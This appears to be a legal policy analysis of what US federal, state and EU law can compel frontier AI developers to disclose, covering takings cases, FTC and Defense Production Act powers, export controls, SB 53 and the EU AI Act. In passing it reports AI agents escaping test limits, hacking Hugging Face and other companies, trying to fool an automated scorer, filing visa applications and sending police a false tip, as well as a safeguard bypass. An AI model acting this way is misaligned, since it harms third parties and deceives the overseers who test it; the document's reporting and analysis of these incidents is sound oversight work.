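The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in its proceedings. If a committee obtained a training method from an agency, a member could read it aloud at a hearing. Committees usually handle such material carefully, but the developer would be relying on them to do so.

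### When does publication take a company's property?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had to send the EPA extensive safety research to register its pesticides. It objected after Congress changed the law to let the agency publish some of that research and use it to assess competitors' products.

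The answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted each piece of research. From 1972 to 1978, the government explicitly promised by law to protect data that a company marked as a trade secret, so publishing that data would break the promise and could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for research it submitted after 1978, because it knew the agency might disclose the research and chose to apply anyway in order to sell pesticides. It also had no claim for research submitted before 1972, when the government had made no such promise. The Trade Secrets Act's general ban on disclosure did not count as one.

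Monsanto could not stop the disclosure even where it counted as a taking. The Constitution lets the government take property for a public purpose if it pays, so Monsanto could only sue for compensation.

Under the ruling, an AI developer would find it hard to claim a taking when an agency receives its training method in confidence, because the secret keeps its value as long as rivals don't have it. If the agency promised confidentiality and later published the method, the government might owe the developer a very large sum. A developer that shares a method voluntarily should therefore want an express promise. Without it, the developer would have only the Trade Secrets Act to rely on and would be in much the same position as Monsanto before 1972.

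The outcome would be less certain if Congress announced in advance that it would publish developers' methods. *Monsanto* suggests that a company that then submitted its methods could not complain. But Monsanto submitted its research in return for the government approval it needed to sell its pesticides. Developers in the United States need no federal licence to release a model, so the government would have less to offer them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court also refused to treat the ordinary right to sell a product as a special benefit that the government can exchange for property.

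A lower court had already reached a similar result for cigarettes. Massachusetts passed a law in 1996 that required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston blocked the law. The court reasoned that publication would destroy the value of recipes the companies had spent heavily to develop and protect, and that the state offered little in return except permission to keep selling cigarettes. It was also not convinced that the lists would do much for public health.

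A state that wanted to publish training methods would face the same objections, although it might have better evidence of a public benefit. The objections would be much weaker if the state only wanted to read the methods itself. Massachusetts faced those objections because it planned to publish the recipes, which would have let other companies copy them.

### xAI's challenge to California

The leading AI case on these questions concerns California's training data law, AB 2013. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a summary of their training data on their own websites. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how much there was, whether it included copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned it or used synthetic data. Because the summary is public, the law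 makes no separate provision for giving the information to officials in confidence.

xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law was too vague to follow. The first argument has some commercial logic. If Patel and Han are right about the value of data, a rival could learn something useful from how xAI chose and prepared its own.

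In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in Los Angeles refused to suspend the law while the case went on. He accepted that details of a data set could be trade secrets, but xAI had described its own data only in general terms and had not shown that it used unusual sources or cleaned its data differently from others. He also thought the free-speech claim was unlikely to succeed, because the information could be of some use to customers judging a model. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether a more detailed disclosure law would be constitutional.

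The case shows that a company can't win by asserting that everything about its training is secret. It has to tell the court what the secret is, in a sealed filing if necessary, and explain why the particular disclosure would reveal it. A statement that the company used some synthetic data reveals little. AB 2013 does not ask for a list of the exact filters a company applied to its data, which could reveal a lot.

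The free-speech argument could matter more than the property argument in the long run, because it can apply even when only officials see the information. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, governments have considerable freedom to make businesses state plain facts about what they sell. Courts are more suspicious of laws that make companies give opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California and other western states considered a California law that required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children. The state's attorney general could demand the reports but had to keep them confidential. The court still found the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made businesses give opinions on a contested subject and pushed them to restrict what children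 could see.

A duty to report a fact, such as the number of operations in a training run or its final loss, would probably survive such a challenge. A duty to explain how a new training method might endanger the public is more vulnerable, even if only one official receives the explanation and keeps it secret.

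## What can the US government compel without a reporting law?

Although Biden's order has been revoked, federal officials can still use several older laws to demand written answers, records or sworn testimony from a company. Congress wrote these laws without AI in mind, but they apply to AI developers much as they apply to other companies. Export licences and government contracts instead let officials attach conditions to something the company wants.

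| Tool | Who can use it | What it takes | What it can reach | How a company can resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | The president, who has delegated it to the Commerce Department among others | A defined inquiry connected to the Act, on which no agency already has adequate data | Written answers, records, premises, sworn testimony | Argue in court that the inquiry has too little to do with national defense |
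| Special reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A decision by the commission, with no need to suspect a violation | Written answers about a company's business and practices | Negotiate narrower questions, or refuse and argue the point in court |
| Civil investigative demand | The FTC | An investigation into possible unfair, deceptive or anticompetitive conduct | Documents, written answers, testimony | Petition the commission to withdraw it, then make the commission go to court |
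| Congressional subpoena | Committees of the House and Senate | A subject on which Congress could legislate | Documents and testimony | Negotiate, or refuse and risk prosecution for contempt |
| Grand jury subpoena | Federal prosecutors | A possible federal crime | Documents and testimony | Ask a judge to cancel it, which seldom works |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department, through BIS | An export of a controlled item, which can include showing it to a foreigner in the United States | Export records, and whatever a licence application requires | Mostly negotiate, because Congress limited court review |
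| Procurement terms | Any agency that buys AI | A contract | Whatever the contract specifies | Decline the contract |

### Is the Defense Production Act still usable?

Biden's reporting requirement relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which, like most of the Act, expires unless Congress renews it. The renewal in force when Biden signed his order ran until 30 September 2025.

Recent government actions suggest that the Defense Production Act is still in force. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), published in October, announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, the part of the Act that pays for production. By law, Title III expires on the same date as section 705. In November, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on barriers to industrial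 3D printing for defense. Newsroom America lists the survey under the Act, and BIS normally relies on section 705 for industry surveys. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agency can sometimes spend money that Congress approved under a law that has since lapsed.

If section 705 is available, Commerce could probably send AI developers another survey like the one of January 2024 without any new law. The Biden administration sent that survey 88 days after its order, and a second one could be quicker because BIS has already worked out most of the questions. The obstacle is political, since President Trump revoked the instruction to collect the reports and nobody in his administration has announced a plan to use section 705 on AI developers.

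### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces competition and consumer-protection law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it make companies answer questions about their business, conduct and management, even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. On 25 January 2024, the day before BIS sent its survey, the FTC used this power on Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It gave them 45 days to describe the deals in which the three cloud companies had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI.

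In January 2025, FTC staff reported that such deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about the developers, so a company like Amazon may know things about Anthropic's models that no government official does. The FTC issued another set of orders in September 2025, requiring seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to report how they tested chatbots for harm to children.

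Neither study was about dangerous capabilities, but section 6(b) is broad enough to allow one that is. The commission could order five developers to list every model they have trained in the past year, released or not, along with who uses it and what its tests showed. A federal paperwork law requires White House approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies, so the FTC usually stops at nine. Nine orders would still cover nearly all frontier AI development in the United States.

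The FTC could also require reports every year, since section 6(b) allows "annual" reports as well as special ones. In the 1970s, the commission made hundreds of large manufacturers report annually on each of their lines of business. Many of them sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the commission in 1978. The FTC could therefore probably impose something close to a standing reporting duty on AI developers under this 1914 law. Developers would object that safety testing has little to do with competition or consumers, and their objection would be strongest for models they never plan to sell.

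When the FTC suspects a company of breaking the law, it can send a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page demand, which the *Washington Post* obtained. It asked where OpenAI got its training data, how it assessed a model's risks before release, and what had happened in a recent leak of users' information. A company has up to 20 days to ask the commission to narrow or withdraw such a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to persuade a federal judge to enforce it.

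### Congress and grand juries

OpenAI had no legal obligation to answer the letters that Representative Casar and Senator Hawley sent it about the Hugging Face breach. A subpoena would have been binding, but only a committee, or a chair the committee has authorized, can issue one. Casar was in the minority party, so he would have needed Republican support to get one.

A congressional committee can subpoena almost any information that would help Congress decide whether to pass a law, which covers nearly everything about frontier AI. The Supreme Court held in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that the recipient of a subpoena can't sue the committee to block it. A company that objects therefore has to refuse to comply, and the two sides usually bargain for months. If bargaining fails, the House or Senate can refer the company for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which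 answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Delay also helps the company, because a House subpoena expires when the Congress that issued it ends, every second January.

Grand juries, which decide whether to bring federal criminal charges, have stronger powers. Prosecutors issue subpoenas in the grand jury's name, and under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a judge can cancel one as irrelevant only if there is no reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation. A company cannot refuse on the ground that its records would incriminate it, because the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers only individuals. The company would have to hand over its logs even if an engineer invoked that protection and declined to testify.

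Prosecutors may have difficulty finding a crime to investigate. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally got into a computer without permission. If an AI agent does this during a test, and the staff running the test neither wanted nor expected it, there may be no person who meets that requirement. Training a dangerous model without telling anyone is not a federal crime. Grand jury secrecy also limits what prosecutors can share. They may pass some information about foreign or terrorist threats to security agencies, but they generally can't give a company's test results to CAISI just because CAISI's staff would find them useful.

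### How far can a demand go?

The leading case on administrative demands is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had won an order against several salt producers for fixing prices, and later told them to file reports showing that they were obeying it. Morton Salt called this a fishing expedition, but the Supreme Court ruled for the FTC. It compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The Court set three conditions, which are easy to meet: the inquiry has to be within the agency's authority, the demand can't be too indefinite, and the information has to be reasonably relevant.

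A request for a list of every training run above a certain size would easily be definite enough, but a request for all documents about safety might not be at a company where half the engineers write about safety every day. The first condition matters most for AI because agencies with broad powers to demand information, such as the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), have authority over subjects that only partly overlap with dangerous models. CAISI knows the most about such models but cannot demand information.

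Officials have less freedom to inspect a business on the spot. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show the register on demand by five votes to four, because the hotelier had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but it counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. An agency that wanted to read an AI company's logs on the spot would therefore probably need a warrant, unless Congress regulated the industry much more closely and the courts agreed that it was comparable to mining. The inspection power in section 705 is subject to the same limit.

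The federal law against false statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001, applies to voluntary answers as well as compelled ones, and carries up to five years in prison. It also punishes hiding an important fact by a trick or scheme, but courts have generally required a legal duty to reveal the fact, so staying silent without such a duty is generally not a violation. In Congress, the law covers investigations authorised by a committee or subcommittee. A company that misled a single member who wrote on his own initiative would probably not be breaking it.

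### Why can't the intelligence agencies simply look?

The NSA can try to break into a Chinese AI company's network to learn about its unreleased models, but it may not do the same to OpenAI. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, restricts what intelligence agencies may collect about "United States persons", a term that includes companies incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls them. Agencies can use information that is public or that a company agrees to give them. To collect most other information, they need a specific reason, such as catching a foreign spy, and must follow rules approved by the attorney general.

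Statutes add limits that a president can't waive by signing a new order. To wiretap someone inside the country for intelligence purposes, the government normally needs a special court to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The CIA has had no subpoena or police powers since Congress created it in 1947. In national security cases, the FBI can demand certain phone, internet and financial records without going to a judge, but this power doesn't cover training logs or test results.

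The government may learn some information by accident, for example if the FBI sees some of an American developer's files while watching a foreign agent steal them. But the United States may sometimes know more about an unreleased model in Hangzhou than about one in San Francisco. This difference is deliberate, as Congress passed the wiretapping law in 1978 after learning that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for political reasons.

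### The government as a customer

An agency can require almost any disclosure in a contract, but a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. The Trump administration has so far used this power with restraint. In a July 2025 order on political bias in the models that agencies buy, President Trump told officials to accept documents such as a model's standing instructions and test results, and to avoid asking for model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

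The government's best-known contract dispute with a developer was about control over how its models could be used. In 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and by early 2026 it wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply, and to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. The label came in February, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, calls the label legally dubious in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and reports that Anthropic was still fighting it in court in mid-June.

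Nobody in that dispute asked Anthropic to disclose anything about how it made its models. But a company that watched the dispute would know that it could lose more than a contract by refusing the Pentagon, and might be more willing to answer the government's questions.

### The June export-control letter

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the letter ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

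Neither side published the letter. Just Security and Rozenshtein think it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often sent such "is-informed" letters about shipments of chips and chipmaking machines to China. They take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a rule requires. Rozenshtein describes the June letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

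Whether the law reaches that far depends on what counts as the export. Model weights are the easiest case, because someone can copy them and send them abroad. The Biden administration briefly put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, before the Trump administration dropped the rule. But a customer in Paris who types a question into Fable never receives the weights, which stay on the company's servers. Commerce could argue that some of the answers are controlled technology, such as instructions for attacking a computer network. That might justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the controlled ones from the rest. Export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of American software. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests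 that they don't already apply.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House official, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted when it refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, that the government had known about them before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

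Outsiders cannot settle this because neither the letter nor the evidence is public. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, so it looked to some as though officials were singling out Anthropic. The government later lifted the controls.

Commerce used the letter to restrict two models, and there is no public sign that it also demanded information. It could have, because a company that needs a licence must submit an application describing the technology and who will receive it. BIS can ask for more information before it decides, and it can attach conditions when it approves. Exporters must also keep their records for five years and produce them on request. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual kind of lawsuit against an agency, so a developer that wants its product back on sale quickly has a strong reason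 to answer BIS's questions.

Export controls could reveal models that a company has told nobody about. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If Commerce put the weights of powerful models back on the control list, a developer would generally need a licence before its foreign engineers could work with the weights of an unreleased model, and would have to describe the model to get one. Few other existing federal powers would apply so early without an official first asking about the model. But Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix safety problems, and could make it hard for American companies to hire abroad. Companies would also press for exemptions for their existing staff, which, if granted, would reduce the burden but also deprive the government of much of the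 information.

The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, later promised to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, a promise developers had reason to believe after June.

### Was the October directive binding?

By the autumn of 2026, officials had grown impatient with how slowly companies admitted to accidents. According to Fischer and Presta, after an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics site for Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to an email address meant for the general public.

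In late September, Anthropic discovered that its test model had filed 20 visa applications with the State Department, and that in July another of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It told the State Department on 8 October and the police at about the same time. According to Hoefer, the police complained that detecting and reporting the tip had taken roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

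The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October. President Trump had named four officials to lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael. They said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process was "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that the officials had not said what would happen to a company that did not comply.

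The officials called reporting a "critical national security obligation" but cited no law. They mentioned the accord that the companies had signed ten days earlier, but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as self-regulation, and the accord's main promises concern internal controls and independent audits. Stan (2026) observed in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force itself has no statutory authority. A White House task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one, so a company would not have broken the law by ignoring the statement.

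The directive is best understood as a warning from people who have real powers in their other jobs, and a company that ignored it might still have regretted doing so. Ferguson can ask the FTC to investigate a company, and Michael can create problems for a Pentagon supplier. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, notes that within days of the accord the FTC had signalled legal action over unsafe AI products.

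The Force's first steps were milder than the warning. It held its first formal meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael got the job of designing a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

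The next day NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. They defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. An incident counts even if no outsider is harmed, and the agencies also wanted to hear about near-misses. The escapes that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would probably qualify.

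On 12 November, officials from the Force changed their approach, telling agencies at a White House meeting that the usual grounds for acting against a company after a cyber incident might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing what they knew. They suggested that agencies limit companies' liability for at least the next 12 months, 金融界 reported. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo of 7 December that went further. It tells agencies to spend a year encouraging companies of all kinds to share information about cyber threats, including incidents they are not legally required to disclose, and to propose ways of protecting those that come forward.

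The change makes sense because, as Hoefer points out, an honest incident report records what failed and when the engineers knew, which is the information a prosecutor or an injured customer would most want. But two months after officials called reporting compulsory, the administration was offering companies a reward for reporting. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required a company to report an AI breakout.

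### What investors learn

Securities law can make a developer publish facts that no security official has asked for. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and listed its shares in November. A company going public must describe its business, finances and main risks, and investors can sue over false or misleading statements. SEC staff also read the draft filing and send questions, which the company normally has to answer before it can sell shares.

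Some of the results would interest an official who wanted to know about training. Anthropic disclosed in November that it had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. It also attributed a quarterly operating loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. An official could infer that Anthropic was short of computing power and planned to get much more. But total spending does not show how much goes to training rather than serving customers, let alone which models the company is training or what they can do.

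The central test in securities law is whether a reasonable investor would think a fact important. That test works well for a model that will bring in a lot of money, but badly for an internal prototype that is good at designing viruses and that nobody intends to sell. Twenty fraudulent visa applications would hardly affect the share price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Companies may also remove commercially sensitive terms from the contracts they file, as long as investors don't need those terms.

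Listed companies must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers threats to the company's own systems and data. If a listed developer's agents broke into the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's did in July, the company would have to consider whether investors needed to know. If the agents attacked only someone else, the rule would probably not apply.

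The Supreme Court has also limited investors' ability to sue over a company's silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), it held unanimously that an omission is fraud under the SEC's main antifraud rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A developer that writes nothing about its unreleased models is therefore safer from such suits than one that calls them harmless. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have been public companies for years, can describe their AI work in general terms because it is one part of a much larger business.

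The SEC can investigate unlisted companies too, because the law against securities fraud protects investors in private companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI after the company's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The SEC was investigating whether anyone had misled investors. Officials knew to ask because the board had made its accusation public.

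### Knowing what to ask

In the best-known cases of 2026, officials or the public learned of a problem before anyone had to use a legal power to uncover it. A business partner, reportedly Amazon, told the government about the flaw in Fable. Anthropic reported its own visa applications, and Hugging Face announced the July breach. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. GovAI finds that the public heard about recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators.

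Officials seldom uncover what AI developers haven't disclosed by issuing subpoenas, because they have to know roughly what to ask for. In June 2026, the right question would have revealed that OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet, but no official appears to have had a reason to ask it.

This weakness matters less for section 705 and section 6(b), because an agency can use them to put general questions to a whole industry. It can demand a list of models without knowing that any particular model exists. If Commerce or the FTC asked each large developer how many times an agent had exceeded its limits in the past year, the companies would have to answer, and a false answer would be a crime. When officials lack such information about companies they already know of, it is partly because they have chosen not to ask.

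The answers would still go out of date. A developer that replied fully in June would not have to mention a model it finished in August unless the agency asked again or had ordered it to keep its answers current. Officials also need to know whom to ask. They would write to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but they might not think of a year-old company started by a few of those firms' former employees that had released nothing and rented its chips from a cloud provider abroad.

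## What do state and European laws require developers to disclose?

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to report some information without being asked. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further, because its regulators can demand a description of how a developer trained a model and can test the model themselves.

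### Three similar laws

New York and Illinois copied much of the wording of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was originally tougher, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, milder version on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which differs from the other two laws mainly in requiring independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

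All three laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition only counts harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. A frontier AI framework is the document in which a company explains how it assesses and manages these risks.

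| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, released or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
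| Published framework | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
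| Risk from internal use | Summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Similar to California, with some say for the state over changes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Permitted redactions in published documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and whatever other laws require | The same | The same, including in the audit report |
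| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

None of these laws requires a developer to announce a training run. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but it may be the only one that knows. Large developers must register in New York and Illinois and give their owners, addresses and three contacts, so those states will know whom to ask, but the developers do not have to list their models. New York had opened registration by mid-November, and its attorney general had created a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

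A young company with little revenue is exempt from most of these duties, unless it belongs to a larger group. It does not have to register, publish a framework or submit summaries about internal use. It must still report critical safety incidents, but in all three states the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Using a model internally or giving an outside evaluator access to it does not count as releasing it. If a developer never releases a model, the state learns about it mainly from the developer's summaries of the risks of internal use.

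### What California learns about internal use

In California, those summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's public-records law.

The law does not specify what a summary must contain. A company could write that it had assessed its internal models during the spring and judged the risk of catastrophe low, without naming the models, saying how many there were or giving any test scores. It could also leave out a worrying event that it did not think could kill 50 people or cost $1 billion. OpenAI could probably have left out the escapes its staff noticed in May 2026 on that basis.

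A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. California closes part of this gap by requiring a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses the risk from internal use, and to follow that framework. But the company writes the framework, so it can decide how often and how thoroughly to assess its models.

The ban on false statements is a more useful limit. A developer may not make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, so a reassuring summary that omitted alarming test results could break the law. The right to redact trade secrets covers only published documents, so it does not apply to the confidential summaries. This makes little practical difference, because a company can leave the details out when it writes the summary.

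*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while officials verify their claims. So far California has developed the first part of this approach much more than the second. Kwon and Casper found that the law provides no independent way to check what a company reports. The state's attorney general can issue subpoenas under older laws, but a reassuring summary gives little reason to investigate.

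Illinois will require more verification from 2028, when each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The state gets only a redacted copy of the auditor's report, even if officials ask to see it. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe.

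New York does not require audits, but the office that runs its program can consider requiring further reports by regulation. It could therefore ask for more detail about internal models without a new law.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, although only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The definition covers four kinds of event:

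- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised copying or changing of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

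The breach hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so deception is the only remaining criterion it might meet. Arnold and Llerena examined that criterion element by element in the week or so after OpenAI's announcement.

**Did the agents use deceptive techniques against OpenAI?** They got around OpenAI's limits and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which looks like deception. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may have just used every available means of completing the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer, which strengthens the case for deception. OpenAI could still argue that the scorer is not one of its "controls or monitoring".

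**Did this happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it?** The agents were taking a test at the time, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met because they knew of nothing suggesting that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company. That seems right, since a test of whether a model can hack isn't designed to find out whether it will attack real targets.

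**Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena think this element is the hardest to satisfy. The breach did little financial damage, and many further events would have to follow for one like it to kill 50 people. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk a little, and the law doesn't specify how much is material. But the definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, and OpenAI didn't know about this one until roughly a week after it ended, so it might also miss something worse.

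A developer must report only if every element is met, and the developer is the first to judge whether it is. OpenAI had a respectable argument that it did not have to report, and California officials agreed that the breach fell below the threshold, according to GovAI. Arnold and Llerena object that such laws require a report only when it is already established that a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, though officials often need a report to find that out.

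Even if the law had clearly required OpenAI to report the incident, California would have learned very little. A report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI would not have had to explain how well it had isolated the agents, what instructions they had received, or whether similar incidents had happened before. Those were among the main questions outsiders asked all summer.

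Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that Wiener called the veto a mistake. Later that month Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a New York bill that would let regulators examine how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed auditors, and perhaps limit the computing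 power that companies use.

### What Europe requires

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold. The smallest cluster reportable under Biden's order could perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours at its theoretical maximum speed.

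A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the Act's drafters expected them to know this before training was complete, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines require them to estimate the amount before the main pre-training run begins. This notification is the closest equivalent in force to the advance notice that BIS wanted in the United States, but it comes only once per model and does not include test results.

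The AI Office can get much more on request. Each developer that sells a model in Europe must keep technical documentation that covers the model's design, its training methods, the main choices behind them, the data, and the amount of computation. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe how the developer tested them. A developer cannot cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold the documentation, although the Act obliges officials to keep it confidential. On paper, this gives EU officials more access to training methods than US federal officials, who can usually only ask for such information.

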